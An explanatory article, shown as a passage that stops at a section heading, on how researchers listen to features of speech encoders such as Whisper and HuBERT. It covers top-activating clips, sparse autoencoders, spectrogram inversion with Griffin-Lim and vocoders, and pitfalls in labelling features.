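# Listening to the features of speech and audio encoders: clips, resynthesis and optimised sounds

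## What is a feature in a speech model, and how can it be turned into sound?

A speech encoder is the part of a speech model that turns audio into a sequence of activation vectors, which are lists of numbers that the rest of the model uses for tasks such as transcribing speech or telling speakers apart. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each number represents, so finding out what a particular number tracks takes experiments. Experimenters can look at pictures to study an image model, and the obvious equivalent for a speech model is to listen, either to recordings that increase the number or to a sound made to increase it. Some of these sounds are clearly a consonant or a laugh, but others are hiss, and it takes some background knowledge to work out whether the hiss comes from the model or from the method used to make the sound.

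The encoders that appear most often are either trained on audio with transcripts or self-supervised, which means they learn without transcripts. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, trained on 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained a self-supervised encoder by hiding stretches of the audio's internal representation and having the network distinguish the right content for each gap from decoys. HuBERT, a related encoder, learns by predicting labels for the hidden stretches.

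### Two seconds of speech inside an encoder

Whisper works at 16,000 samples a second, so the waveform of two seconds of speech is a list of 32,000 values. The first step turns this list into a mel spectrogram, which shows how the sound's energy is spread over time and frequency. A 25-millisecond window slides along the waveform in steps of 10 milliseconds. At each step, a Fourier transform measures the strength of each frequency inside the window, filters pool the frequencies into 80 bands (narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching human hearing), and a logarithm compresses the result. The spectrogram for two seconds of speech has 200 columns of 80 numbers.

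Two small convolution layers then pass over the columns. The second moves two columns at a time, which halves their number to 100 frames of 20 milliseconds each. A stack of transformer blocks then updates the vector at every frame using information from the other frames. Whisper tiny, the smallest version, has 4 blocks and 384 numbers per frame; the large version has 32 blocks and 1,280 numbers per frame. Even in the tiny model, two seconds of speech occupy 100 × 384 = 38,400 numbers at each block, compared with 16,000 in the spectrogram. A layer therefore has room to keep everything in the spectrogram, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

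Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time and pads anything shorter, so its encoder always outputs 1,500 frames, one for every 0.02 seconds. Multiplying a frame's number by 0.02 gives its time in the recording, so frame 312 is at 6.24 seconds. Ellena Reid's *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023) tests whether frames really correspond to these times. She replaced the first 50 frames of the encoder's output (one second) with frames computed from padding, and the first two words disappeared from the transcript. Replacing frames 150 to 175 (3 to 3.5 seconds) removed three words from the middle, "answer hot questions", and left the rest unchanged.

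A frame number identifies where a feature peaked but gives less information about how much of the recording the peak depended on, because the transformer blocks can carry information from anywhere in the 30 seconds. Reid also restricted each frame to its nearest neighbours. With 75 on either side (1.5 seconds each way), the transcript of her example lost its opening words and garbled a few others but stayed recognisable. With 10 on either side, the transcript was empty. So the useful context is local, but much wider than a single 20-millisecond frame.

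Wav2vec 2.0 runs seven convolution layers with learned filters directly on the waveform, without computing a spectrogram. The layers have strides of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which multiply to 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds. Each output vector depends on 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds. Since the last window has to fit inside the recording, one second gives 49 frames and two seconds give 99. The timing is nearly the same as Whisper's, but a waveform constructed for wav2vec 2.0 can be played as it is, while a spectrogram constructed for Whisper first has to be converted to a waveform.

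### Units, features and dictionaries

A unit is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. Some layers are more likely than others to contain meaningful units. Each transformer block contains a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), that widens the vector fourfold, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and narrows the vector again. Whisper tiny has 4 × 384 = 1,536 of these widened coordinates per block, which people usually call its neurons. *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* (Sadov, 2024) explains that these neurons are promising because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which encourages meaningful features to line up with single coordinates during training. Nothing similar happens in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match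 without changing the model's behaviour.

A feature is either a single unit or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted mixture of units, that researchers study for what it responds to. Some units respond mainly to one sound, such as an MLP neuron in Whisper tiny that responds to "m". Others respond to several sounds, and the usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has units.

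A toy case shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the training data hold three sounds worth telling apart: a hum, a click and a hiss. The network can give the hum the direction (1, 0), the click (0, 1) and the hiss (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron now reads 0.7 for a full hiss and 0.7 for a softish hum, two sounds with nothing in common. The arrangement is cheap as long as the three sounds seldom occur together, since a moderate hum and a moderate click at the same moment would be indistinguishable from a hiss. (Real examples in speech are often tamer. Reid found a neuron that responds to "sh", "ch" and "j" at different strengths, and Sadov objects, fairly, that these sound alike anyway, so a weaker response might only mean a poorer match to one sound.)

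A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo the mixing. It is a separate small network that somebody trains on a layer's activation vectors after the speech model is finished. It rewrites each vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The subscripts refer to the SAE's own encoder and decoder, not the speech encoder. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature direction of feature $j$, the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction, scaled by $f_j(x)$. Training lowers the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ while the function $\sigma$, or an extra penalty, keeps the number of active features small. In the toy case, sparsity resolves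 the ambiguity because writing the vector (0.7, 0.7) as hiss takes only one dictionary entry, while writing it as hum plus click takes two.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base. Both models represent each frame with 768 numbers, and each SAE's dictionary has 6,144 directions, about 50 of which are active at a time. Some features respond to laughter, others to sighs or to particular phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language). Which features an SAE learns depends partly on its random start. Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs twice on the same activations from different random starts and counted the features that had a counterpart in the other run that switched on for largely the same data. They report that more than half did. Their HuBERT figures support this at layer 10 (4,295 of 6,144) and narrowly at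 layer 12 (3,164), but not at layer 1 (419). Someone listening to an SAE feature from an early layer of HuBERT is therefore quite likely hearing something that a second training run would not have produced.

### Why a spectrogram is not yet a sound

The calculation behind a spectrogram, the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), gives a complex number for every window and every frequency. The size of that number, its magnitude, is the strength of the frequency. Its angle, the phase, is the point in its cycle at which the component stands. With both, one can run the transform backwards and get the waveform. A mel spectrogram keeps neither intact. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Neural Vocoder from Range-Null Space Decomposition*, write it as

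$$X^{\text{mel}} = \log(\mathcal{A}\,|S|)$$

where $S$ is the complex spectrogram, the bars discard the phase, and the matrix $\mathcal{A}$ pools frequencies into mel bands.

The pooling loses some detail. A window of 400 samples, as in Whisper, yields 201 distinct frequencies, which $\mathcal{A}$ combines into 80 bands. Li and colleagues split the magnitudes $|S|$ into $\mathcal{A}^{\dagger}\mathcal{A}|S|$, where $\mathcal{A}^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\mathcal{A}$, and the remainder $(I-\mathcal{A}^{\dagger}\mathcal{A})|S|$. The mel spectrogram fully determines the first part but carries no information about the second, which has at least 121 free dimensions in every column.

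Losing the phase makes the reconstruction sound worse than this. Whisper's successive windows overlap by 15 milliseconds. To rebuild a steady 200 Hz tone, the pieces from neighbouring windows have to line up crest to crest where they overlap. If one piece is half a cycle out, its crests line up with the other's troughs and the tone cancels. Speech has dozens of such components at any moment, and random phases make them blur together.

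Phase is recoverable to a degree, thanks to the same overlap. A single magnitude gives no hint of its angle, as Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm* puts the matter in its textbook account, but neighbouring windows partly cover the same stretch of sound, and neighbouring frequencies leak into one another. Most combinations of angles would contradict each other. The Griffin-Lim algorithm, which dates from 1984, searches for a combination that does not:

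1. If the starting point is a mel spectrogram, estimate the full set of magnitudes first. *Structured Spectral Compression based Low-Bitrate Secure Speech Communications for Internet of Things* (2026) gives a standard recipe, non-negative least squares: find magnitudes, none below zero, that come closest to the given mel values after pooling.
2. Give every entry a random phase.
3. Run the STFT backwards to get a waveform. Where overlapping windows disagree, they average out.
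4. Run the STFT forwards on that waveform. The new phases now belong to an actual sound, but the magnitudes have drifted.
5. Keep the new phases, put the target magnitudes back, and return to step 3.

librosa, a widely used Python library for audio, does 32 rounds by default, with a momentum term that speeds up convergence. Each round of the basic algorithm reduces the squared mismatch between the magnitudes of the waveform and the target. That is no guarantee of a good answer, because the search can settle in a place from which no small step improves matters. *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012) demonstrates that Griffin-Lim often fails to recover a signal even from its true magnitudes and after several fresh starts. In Aalto University's demonstration it recovers a high sine tone decently and gets stuck on a low one; real speech comes out well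 overall, with a distortion that is easy to hear. *Phase reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural network* (2018) describes the typical damage as extra reverberation and "phasiness".

A worse problem is that a network or an optimiser may produce a spectrogram that no waveform could have. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) reports that, for some of these artificial spectrograms, more iterations never give good audio. A harsh, watery sound may therefore come from Griffin-Lim rather than from the feature. A simple precaution is to put an ordinary recording through the same steps to learn what the damage sounds like by itself.

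A vocoder is any algorithm or network that makes a waveform from a spectrogram or other acoustic features. Griffin-Lim is one, but it uses no knowledge of what speech sounds like, whereas a neural vocoder learns this from recordings. *HiFi-GAN* (Kong, Kim and Bae, 2020) trains a generator network that stretches an 80-band mel spectrogram, layer by layer, to the length of the waveform. Other networks, called discriminators, learn at the same time to tell the generator's output from real recordings. Some of them take in only every second, third, fifth, seventh or eleventh sample, which makes faults in periodic patterns such as voicing easy to catch. The generator is trained to produce output that the discriminators accept as real and whose mel spectrogram matches that of the true recording. Listeners rated the results 4.36 out of 5, against 4.45 for the real recordings, but the spectrograms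 came from real speech by the same single speaker the network was trained on.

The drawback of a neural vocoder is that it fills in what the spectrogram leaves out with whatever its training data make likely. In *LA-VocE* (2022), a paper on cleaning up noisy speech, Griffin-Lim scored well below a trained HiFi-GAN on measures of quality and intelligibility. A HiFi-GAN trained on matching data also beat copies trained on two other speech collections on all six measures. If the choice of speech corpus makes that much difference, a speech vocoder may well turn the spectrogram of a door slam, or of a stranger sound, into something that sounds partly like a voice. Vocoders also usually need retraining when settings such as sample rate and window length change, as Li and colleagues point out, and Kong and colleagues used 22 kHz audio and longer windows than Whisper's. In *PhaseGAN* (2026), Zhang,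 Zhang and colleagues still name phase as the main obstacle to both quality and efficiency.

### What image models have that sound lacks

The idea of building an input to activate a feature comes from work on image models. The method, called activation maximisation, starts from a random image $x$, computes how the response $f$ of a chosen unit would change with each pixel, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise that response: $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\partial f/\partial x$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The network's weights stay fixed. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran 1,000 steps per image on several networks. In MobileNet, a small image classifier, the early layers produced edges and stripes, the middle ones honeycombs and spirals, and the later ones fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. Optimising pixels directly tends to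 produce high-frequency noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a viewer, so Zhu and Cangelosi optimised the image's frequency components instead, and shifted, scaled or rotated the image between steps. Constraints like these, which keep a synthetic input close to natural ones, are called priors.

Sound clips are slower to compare than pictures, whatever the model. A viewer can see at a glance what fifty pictures in a grid share, but fifty two-second clips take a hundred seconds to play one after another, and by the end the listener is comparing the last with a memory of the first. Playing ten such clips for each of the 1,536 MLP neurons in one block of Whisper tiny would take eight and a half hours. Doing the same for every feature in one of Aparin and colleagues' dictionaries would take thirty-four hours. Sadov's browsing tool eases this by showing mel spectrograms with coloured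 bars where the feature is active. These are quick to scan, but few people can identify a consonant from a spectrogram.

Errors also spread further in audio than in images. A wrong phase affects the whole window it belongs to and the windows beside it, whereas a few wrong pixels leave a picture legible. A spectrogram that looks good can therefore sound bad. In the LA-VocE comparison, for example, Griffin-Lim did clearly worse on quality and intelligibility but remained competitive on two measures of spectral distance.

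### Four ways to make a feature audible

Suppose somebody has come across a feature in Whisper that seems to go with "sh", and wants to hear it.

The easiest method is to run a dataset through the encoder and play the top-activating clips, those on which the feature reaches its highest values. These are real recordings, so phase is not a problem, but they only show what accompanies high activation. Ten clips that contain a "sh" may also all be of people speaking close to a cheap microphone, and listening to them cannot establish which of the two the feature responds to. The choice of dataset also matters, since a feature for coughs will look like a feature for something else in a collection of audiobooks. Reid, who relied on clips, names this bias as a limitation of her work.

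One can also isolate the part of a single recording that activates a feature. The frame number shows where the activation peaks. One then silences everything except a fifth of a second around the peak, runs the encoder again, and checks whether the feature still responds. Unlike a playlist of clips that activate the feature, this tests what causes the activation, but the result holds only for that recording. The cut also introduces a sound that may not have been in the model's training data.

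Resynthesis turns activations back into audio. It usually needs an inverter, a network trained to convert a layer's activations into a spectrogram or waveform. Listening to the inverter's output tests what information the layer keeps. If the words are the same but the voice is different, the layer has probably dropped the speaker's identity, unless the inverter was too weak to recover it. This kind of test covers the whole layer rather than a single feature. To hear the "sh" feature, one would have to change that feature's value, resynthesise, and compare the result with an unedited version. If a neural vocoder produces the final waveform, some of what the listener hears comes from the vocoder's training.

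Finally, one can optimise a sound from scratch, as with images, to find an input that is sufficient for high activation. Zhu and Cangelosi see an advantage over natural examples, which is that optimisation separates what causes a response from what only accompanies it. The sound of a cheap microphone, for example, will appear in the result only if it raises the activation. For the "sh" feature, the result might be a band of noise at a few kilohertz with no speech in it. That would be a true finding about the feature, but listeners might not be able to name the sound.

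## What do the clips that activate a feature most reveal?

Top-activating clips are the easiest evidence to collect about a feature, since finding them takes no gradients and no second network. The weak step is labelling the feature from them. Someone who hears an "m" in all ten clips may be right to label the feature "m", but the clips would sound the same if the feature also responded less strongly to other sounds, or if the dataset happened to contain no sound that activated it more strongly.

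### From a feature number to a playlist

Projects differ in the details, but the procedure comes to this:

1. Cut a dataset into short clips and run each one through the encoder. With a two-second clip in Whisper, keep the first 100 frames and ignore the other 1,400, which correspond to padding.
2. Record the feature's value at every frame.
3. Rank the clips by the feature's highest value in each (its peak) and keep the top ten or twenty. Allowing only one clip per speaker stops a single voice from filling the list.
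4. Convert the frame number of each peak into a time and mark a window around it.
5. Make the window louder than the rest of the clip, with short fades at the edges so that the change in volume does not click.
6. Play the clips in a row and write down what they have in common.

Suppose a Whisper neuron peaks at frame 87 of a two-second clip. The frame starts at 87 × 0.02 = 1.74 seconds, so its middle is at 1.75 seconds. A 0.4-second window centred there runs from 1.55 to 1.95 seconds, or from sample 24,800 to sample 31,200. A boost of 12 decibels multiplies the samples in the window by about 4. A peak at 0.2 of full scale rises to 0.8, but a peak at 0.3 would rise to 1.2 and distort. In that case it is better to divide everything outside the window by 4, which gives the same contrast. A 10-millisecond fade takes 160 samples at each edge.

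Reid made the clips for *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* by amplifying the audio around the peak activation. Unlike cutting that window out, this keeps the rest of the clip audible, which helps because an 80-millisecond consonant is hard to identify when played alone but easy when amplified in the middle of a word. The amplification is only for the listener and is added after the encoder has processed the clip at its original volume.

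### Jasper: counting words, phonemes and speakers

In 2021 a research team applied the method to every layer of Jasper, a convolutional speech recogniser. Jasper's encoder has ten blocks of five convolutional sub-blocks, and each channel in a sub-block's output is a unit. For every unit, the team found the 20 half-second segments that activated it most, made them playable, and counted how often each word and phoneme occurred in them. A listener could guess from the words for one unit in a shallow layer, for instance, that it responded to the vowel /o/, then check that guess against the phoneme count.

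That unit's segments also came mostly from men. Many other units showed the same pattern, so the team counted a unit as gender-dominated if more than 90 per cent of its segments, or at least 19 out of 20, came from speakers of one gender. If half the recordings were of men and the segments were independent draws, about one unit in 25,000 would pass this threshold by chance; if 70 per cent were of men, about one in 130 would. The true rates are somewhat higher because one speaker can supply several segments, so the draws are not quite independent. Gender-dominated units were common in the shallow layers and became rarer with depth, and the team concluded that the deep layers discard information about the speaker.

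The evidence is better for the shallow layers than for the deep ones. A playlist with 19 men is good evidence that a unit depends on something about men's voices, probably pitch. But when a playlist has ten men and ten women, it shows only that this one unit does not, and the layer could still encode the speaker's gender as a small difference spread over hundreds of units, none of which would pass the 90 per cent threshold.

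The team also tried to remove the speaker's influence from the labels by averaging a unit's response to each word or phoneme across speakers and ranking the averages, rather than ranking individual utterances. Suppose a unit reaches 9 on one man's "road" but averages 3 over everybody who says it, while on "no" it never exceeds 6 but averages 5. Ranking by peak would put "road" first, but ranking by average puts "no" first, which better describes what the unit does for speakers in general. The unit is still just as sensitive to the speaker, though. If it really responds to a low-pitched /o/, the label "o" is incomplete because averaging has hidden the effect of pitch. The method also needs transcripts with timings, and the averages for words that only a few people in the dataset say still depend on who those people are.

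The team measured each unit's complexity by the average number of phonemes in the words that activated it. These words were shorter on average in shallow layers than in deep ones, which fits the usual view that simple patterns combine into complex ones. The measure is indirect, because every convolution widens the stretch of sound that a unit depends on. A half-second segment may contain everything that affects a shallow unit but only part of what affects a deep one, so the words in it may be an incomplete guide to what activates the deep unit.

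### Fifty neurons in Whisper tiny

Reid used a dataset of 10,000 two-second clips. Her main result is a table of the first 50 MLP neurons in the third of Whisper tiny's four encoder blocks, listing the sound that each neuron's top clips shared. Ten neurons have no label, two respond to noise and one responds to a microphone turning on. The other 37 are labelled with speech sounds, such as "m", "l", "st" or "or/all". Several labels repeat, including "w" for three neurons and "th" for two.

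The table lists neurons in numerical order rather than only the best examples, so three in four is a fair first estimate for the block, although 50 out of 1,536 neurons is a small sample. The table does not record how many clips matched each label, so "m" might mean that all ten clips matched or only six.

Reid also trained SAEs on the residual stream of the last two blocks and listened to their features in the same way. She presents six: "r", "n" and "p" from the last block, and "l", "an/in/on" and the vowel of "time" and "try" from the one before. These are much like the sounds that activate the neurons. She doesn't say how many SAE features lacked a label, so the examples cannot show whether SAE features are easier to name than neurons.

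In a comment under the forum copy of *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid wrote that she could find no "listenable" features in layers 0 and 1, and guessed that they respond to frequency patterns more than to sounds people recognise. In Jasper, by contrast, the shallow layers seemed to respond to phonemes. Aparin and colleagues also found SAE features for laughter in the first encoder layer of both Whisper-small and HuBERT. These cases differ in the size of the model, the use of neurons or SAE features, and the amount of laughter in the clips. Reid's remark is better read as a report about neurons in one small model, with one set of clips, than as a rule about early layers.

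### The same neurons, heard again

Sadov repeated Reid's search with his own code and a different way of presenting the results, and the strongest activations agreed with her table. Such replications are rare in the interpretation of audio models, so this one deserves some weight. His feature browser is public, so anyone can extend the work. Entering a neuron's number brings up the recordings that activate it most, and capping the activation value brings up recordings from further down the ranking.

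A user can also record or upload a clip to the browser and see which features it activates most. The tool's code page, *FREUD*, recommends starting this way: upload a sound, note the top features, and then check whether the recordings that activate those features most contain the same sound. Sadov found this more productive than going through feature numbers at random. It also lets the listener form a hypothesis from the uploaded clip before hearing those recordings, which can then contradict it.

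Neuron 38 shows how much a label can depend on the listener and the clips. Reid heard a microphone turning on. Sadov, who searched the audiobook recordings in LibriSpeech, labelled it the start of an exclamation, with a question mark. Both descriptions would fit a neuron that responds to a sudden rise in energy after quiet. The strongest example could be a click in a dataset with many cheap microphones and "Oh!" in an audiobook. The clips alone cannot confirm this, but testing the neuron with short bursts of noise, tones and claps after silence could.

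Sadov then looked at negative values. The most negative values of neuron 0 fell on "m", just as its high values did, although one would expect them to mark the clear absence of an "m". For neuron 1 (the "sh", "ch" and "j" neuron), values between −0.17 and −0.15 tended to come just before and just after a strong positive peak. He took this as evidence that the neurons do not represent sounds linearly, so raising or lowering a value does not correspond to more or less of a sound.

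There is a duller explanation, which follows from the function that produces these values. The neurons that Reid and Sadov studied are outputs of GELU, defined as $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For large positive inputs the output is nearly the same as the input. For large negative inputs it is nearly zero. Between them the function dips to a minimum of about −0.17, at an input of about −0.75. Suppose the input to the neuron is −4 when no "m" is present and 3 in the middle of one. As an "m" begins and ends, five successive frames might have these values:

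| | Before | Onset | Middle | Ending | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to GELU | −4 | −0.8 | 3 | −0.7 | −4 |
| Output of GELU | −0.0001 | −0.17 | 3.0 | −0.17 | −0.0001 |

The most negative outputs are at the edges of the "m", because the neuron's input passes through the dip as it rises and again as it falls. Where there is definitely no "m", the output is almost zero. If this explanation is right, a strongly negative output means a partial match. That would also explain why Sadov usually heard "s", which partly resembles "sh", when negative values of neuron 1 occurred on their own. The explanation assumes that the neuron's input is usually well below −0.75, and one could check this by ranking clips by the input to GELU instead of the output. Until then, listeners should not treat the lowest-ranked clips as the opposite of the highest-ranked ones.

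### Pictures and captions in place of listening

Aparin and colleagues chose 1,000 recordings from five datasets (two of varied and emotional speech, one of audiobooks and two of everyday sounds) and listened to the top samples for only some of their SAE features. They added two procedures that reduce the amount of listening.

The first averages spectrograms. It takes the recordings with the highest values, cuts a one-second window from the mel spectrogram around each frame where the feature is active, and computes the mean of all the windows, point by point. The mean preserves whatever stays in the same place relative to the active frame and blurs the rest. The average was used to look for features that mark the edges of speech. It should show energy to the right of centre for a feature that marks the beginning, and to the left for one that marks the end. Features 3249 and 3081 in HuBERT's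 layer 11 fit these descriptions. This would have been hard to notice from a playlist, since a listener hears speech in every clip and has no reason to attend to which half of the window it occupies. But averaging also blurs real regularities. The vowel "a" has harmonics at different frequencies when spoken by a child and by a man, so the mean of the two resembles neither.

The second procedure replaces the human listener with a captioning model, a network that writes a sentence about a recording. Aparin and colleagues took the frames in the top samples where the feature's value exceeded 0.1, joined them end to end, and split the result into two-second chunks. The captioning model described each chunk, and a language model merged the descriptions into one label. The procedure found features for sounds that the datasets' own labels did not mention, including ringing alarms, high-pitched beeping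 and birds chirping.

The captioning model did badly with speech. A feature that responds to "ba" received the label "a man is speaking". Aparin and colleagues blame the model's training data, which were mainly music and sound effects, and add that a chunk made of one vowel from many people can sound like a conversation. A two-second chunk holds 100 frames. If the feature is active for four frames in each "ba", the chunk consists of 25 fragments of 80 milliseconds, possibly from 25 speakers, with an abrupt join between each pair. Few people would recognise "ba" in that either. A person might recognise it in a chunk of whole words with the fragment made louder, as in Reid's clips, but a captioning model might still produce only the label "a man is speaking".

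### Which clips count as the top?

Ranking by peak is one choice among several. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, argue against relying on the strength of activation alone. They studied Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts audio, and trained SAEs on its language-model layers, so their features lie further from the sound than those of a speech encoder. A single step of audio is so short, they reason, that a high value may come from a fragment with no recognisable sound in it. They therefore score each clip by the product of two numbers, the feature's mean value over the clip and its coverage, which is the share of steps at which the feature is active:

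$$r = \mu \cdot c$$

To compare ranking rules, Faisal and colleagues generated a name for each feature from its four best clips and matched the names to the labels of FSD50K, a collection of sound effects. They scored the match by F1, which combines the share of names that are right with the share of labels that some name matches. Names from random clips scored 0.15, compared with 0.42 when clips were ranked by mean value, 0.45 by coverage and 0.60 by their product. Expert annotators also listened to the clips for 50 concepts and gave the generated names an average rating of 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for names from ordinary units. However, these concepts had already been filtered, because the team named only the 5,000 features whose top clips were most alike according to a separate audio model, so the rating is weak evidence about an average feature.

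The product suits sounds that last, such as rain, engines and music, and FSD50K is a test of just such everyday sounds. For speech it can go wrong. Suppose a feature responds strongly to "t" and faintly to hiss, and two clips of 100 frames each contain one of these:

| Clip | Active frames | Value when active | Peak | Mean | Coverage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sharp "t" | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
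| Faint hiss | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Ranking by peak puts the "t" first, but ranking by the product puts the hiss first by a factor of about 30. A listener would then hear twenty clips of hiss and write down "hiss". For phonemes, ranking by peak is safer, with the surrounding context left in so that the fragment is recognisable.

There are still few features that anyone can listen to. Sadov's browser has some, and Faisal and colleagues posted clips for a selection of concepts from each layer they studied. Aparin and colleagues have a demonstration page, and their code release includes functions that rank clips by a feature's value and cut the spectrogram windows around it. The release also includes trained SAEs for every encoder layer of models up to Whisper-large-v3, so anyone can build a playlist for a large speech encoder without training anything.

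### Responses below the top of the list

Reid's 10,000 clips contain a million frames. Ten top clips with one peak each cover only ten of those frames. A feature could also respond to something else, at half the strength, in a thousand other frames, and someone who heard only the top clips would not know.

The remedy is to also listen to clips that activate the feature less strongly. A listener can divide the range between zero and the feature's maximum activation into bands, such as five of equal width, and draw a few clips at random from each. From the top ten clips alone, a listener would have assigned one sound each to neurons 1 and 3. By sampling across the range, Reid found that neuron 1 responds to more than one consonant. For neuron 3, she heard a hard "c" in one range and "g" in another.

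It helps to note how many frames fall in each band. If the top band holds 50 frames and the second-lowest holds 50,000, five clips from each give a false idea of what the feature usually responds to. Aparin and colleagues searched for SAE features that could, with a suitable threshold, separate recordings with a certain label from all the others. Their best feature for whispered speech, in HuBERT's layer 4, reached an F1 of 0.6. A detector with that score might miss four in ten whispers and be wrong about four in ten of the recordings it picks out, even if its top ten clips were all whispers.

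Clips from lower bands do not settle whether a neuron with a mixed response is tuned to both sounds or only one. Hard "c" and "g" differ mainly in whether the vocal cords vibrate, so Sadov's objection to the first case, that the sound with the weaker response may just be a poorer match, applies here too. Comparing the clearest examples of each sound can help. If a perfectly pronounced "g" never gets above half of the maximum while a mumbled "c" often does, the neuron is tuned to "c" and responds to "g" because it is similar. If clear examples of two unrelated sounds reach similar values, the feature more plausibly responds to both. Some of Sadov's SAE features look like this. One in a large Whisper model responds to bleating animals, human laughter and bird calls, and another to bells, buzzing and honking. Even these sounds may share a property, such as a rapid wobble in pitch or loudness,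 and natural clips will seldom rule that out.

### Sounds the dataset does not contain

A search can only return sounds that are in the dataset. In his work on background noise, Sadov first searched audiobooks and found features for phonemes, word boundaries and pauses. He then trained an SAE on the middle block of a large Whisper model with AudioSet, a broad collection of sounds, and searched a set of environmental recordings. This time he found features for laughter, keyboards, coughing and crying infants. Because the SAE also changed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the clips, but nobody could have labelled a feature "keyboard clacking" from audiobooks.

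The same risk applies to music. In Whisper-small, music accounted for roughly 20 to 28 per cent of the specialised responses that Aparin and colleagues detected at the level of whole recordings. Someone who ran only speech through the model would still get a top ten for each of those features, and would probably find a speech sound to name it after. A simple safeguard is to compare the feature's peak in the playlist with its peak on quite different material. If a feature peaks at 2 on speech and at 9 on a violin, the speech clips are a poor basis for its label.

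Even whether two features count as the same depends on the data. Aparin and colleagues counted 3,164 features in HuBERT's layer 12 that reappeared in a second training run when they used audiobooks, but only 1,826 when they used FSD50K. Some of the gap may arise because the FSD50K sample had about a tenth as many frames. Still, two features can activate together throughout an audiobook and respond differently to other sounds, such as a dog's bark.

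Varied data should include damaged recordings as well as more kinds of sound. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues trained SAEs on seven audio encoders and corrupted the input in controlled ways. In a Whisper encoder, the activation vectors kept roughly the same direction, but the sparse features that a classifier relied on stopped responding. So a feature labelled "cough" from clean clips may respond only to clean coughs. Batra and colleagues also found that speech encoders spread the evidence for a label over many features with mixed responses, whereas CLAP, a model trained on audio with captions, concentrated it in about eight features per label. Playlists for speech encoder features are therefore likely to be harder to name.

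Adding data creates another problem because the most common material tends to dominate. Aparin and colleagues warn that their test recordings were largely speech, and that small but frequent responses to speech pushed the automatic labels towards speech and obscured rarer sounds. Drawing the same number of clips from each kind of recording would reduce this bias, but sounds that no collection contains would still have to be constructed.

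### Sounds that merely come along

The clips that most activate a feature may not distinguish between two explanations of it. In Whisper's text decoder, the part that writes the transcript, Reid labelled one neuron "numbers", particularly those ending in "th", on the basis of ten clips. Nine of them include a number, such as "the 8th", "of 16th" and "3,000", but nine also include a "th" sound. The exceptions are "at 5", which has a number and no "th", and "Amen Perth", which has a "th" and no number. Each exception counts against one explanation, and the other eight clips fit both. Testing the neuron on clips of "five", "nine" and "forty", together with clips of "path" and "both", would help separate the explanations more than another hundred clips from the top of the list.

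The same thing happens with environmental sounds. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) looked for neurons in a self-supervised audio model that were active mainly for certain classes of sound, and compared the classes across two datasets. The train neurons from one dataset overlapped more with the wind neurons from the other than with its train neurons. They think the likely reason is wind noise in the train recordings. A train's rumble also sounds a bit like wind, which would produce the same overlap even in clean recordings. Someone who played the top clips of such a neuron would hear one train after another and have no reason to suspect a connection with wind.

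A partial remedy is to compare the clips at both ends of the ranking. Wu, Lin and Weng (2024), in *AND*, had a captioning model describe the recordings with the highest and the lowest values for a neuron, and had a language model summarise what each group shared. They then deleted from the first summary any point that closely resembled a point in the second. If every recording in the dataset is free of noise, both summaries will mention how clear the sound is, and that point is deleted. This removes traits shared by the whole dataset, but it does not remove the wind, because the recordings with the lowest values have neither trains nor wind.

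Shorter windows help when an unwanted sound comes before or after the one that activates the feature. If every clip contains the word "show", a 0.4-second window may hold the whole word, while a 0.1-second window around the peak may hold only the "sh". But shorter windows are harder to recognise, and they may leave out some of the sound that produced the peak, because Whisper's frames draw on more than a second of context.

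Some features are defined by context that a short window cuts out. In the largest Whisper model, Sadov found one SAE feature that responds to the silence before speech, and another that responds to the gap between two words where one would expect a comma. A tenth of a second around either peak contains only silence. The listener needs to hear the words on both sides, so it is probably best to play each clip twice, with a wide window and a narrow one.

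Shortening a clip cannot separate sounds that occur at the same moment. Even a very short cut will still contain both the train and the wind, or both the "sh" and the microphone's hum. Separating them requires filtering out some frequencies. The encoder can then be run again on the filtered clip to see whether the feature still responds.

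## Can the part of a clip that excites a feature be played on its own?

A mask can help separate sounds that occur together, such as the train and the wind, by keeping certain frequencies at certain moments and silencing the rest. It is a table of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each cell of the recording's spectrogram. Cutting a clip in time is the special case in which all the numbers in each column are the same. To hear what excites a feature, a researcher finds which cells raise its value, makes a mask from them, multiplies the spectrogram by the mask, and converts the result to a waveform using the phase of the original recording.

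### From a feature to a mask

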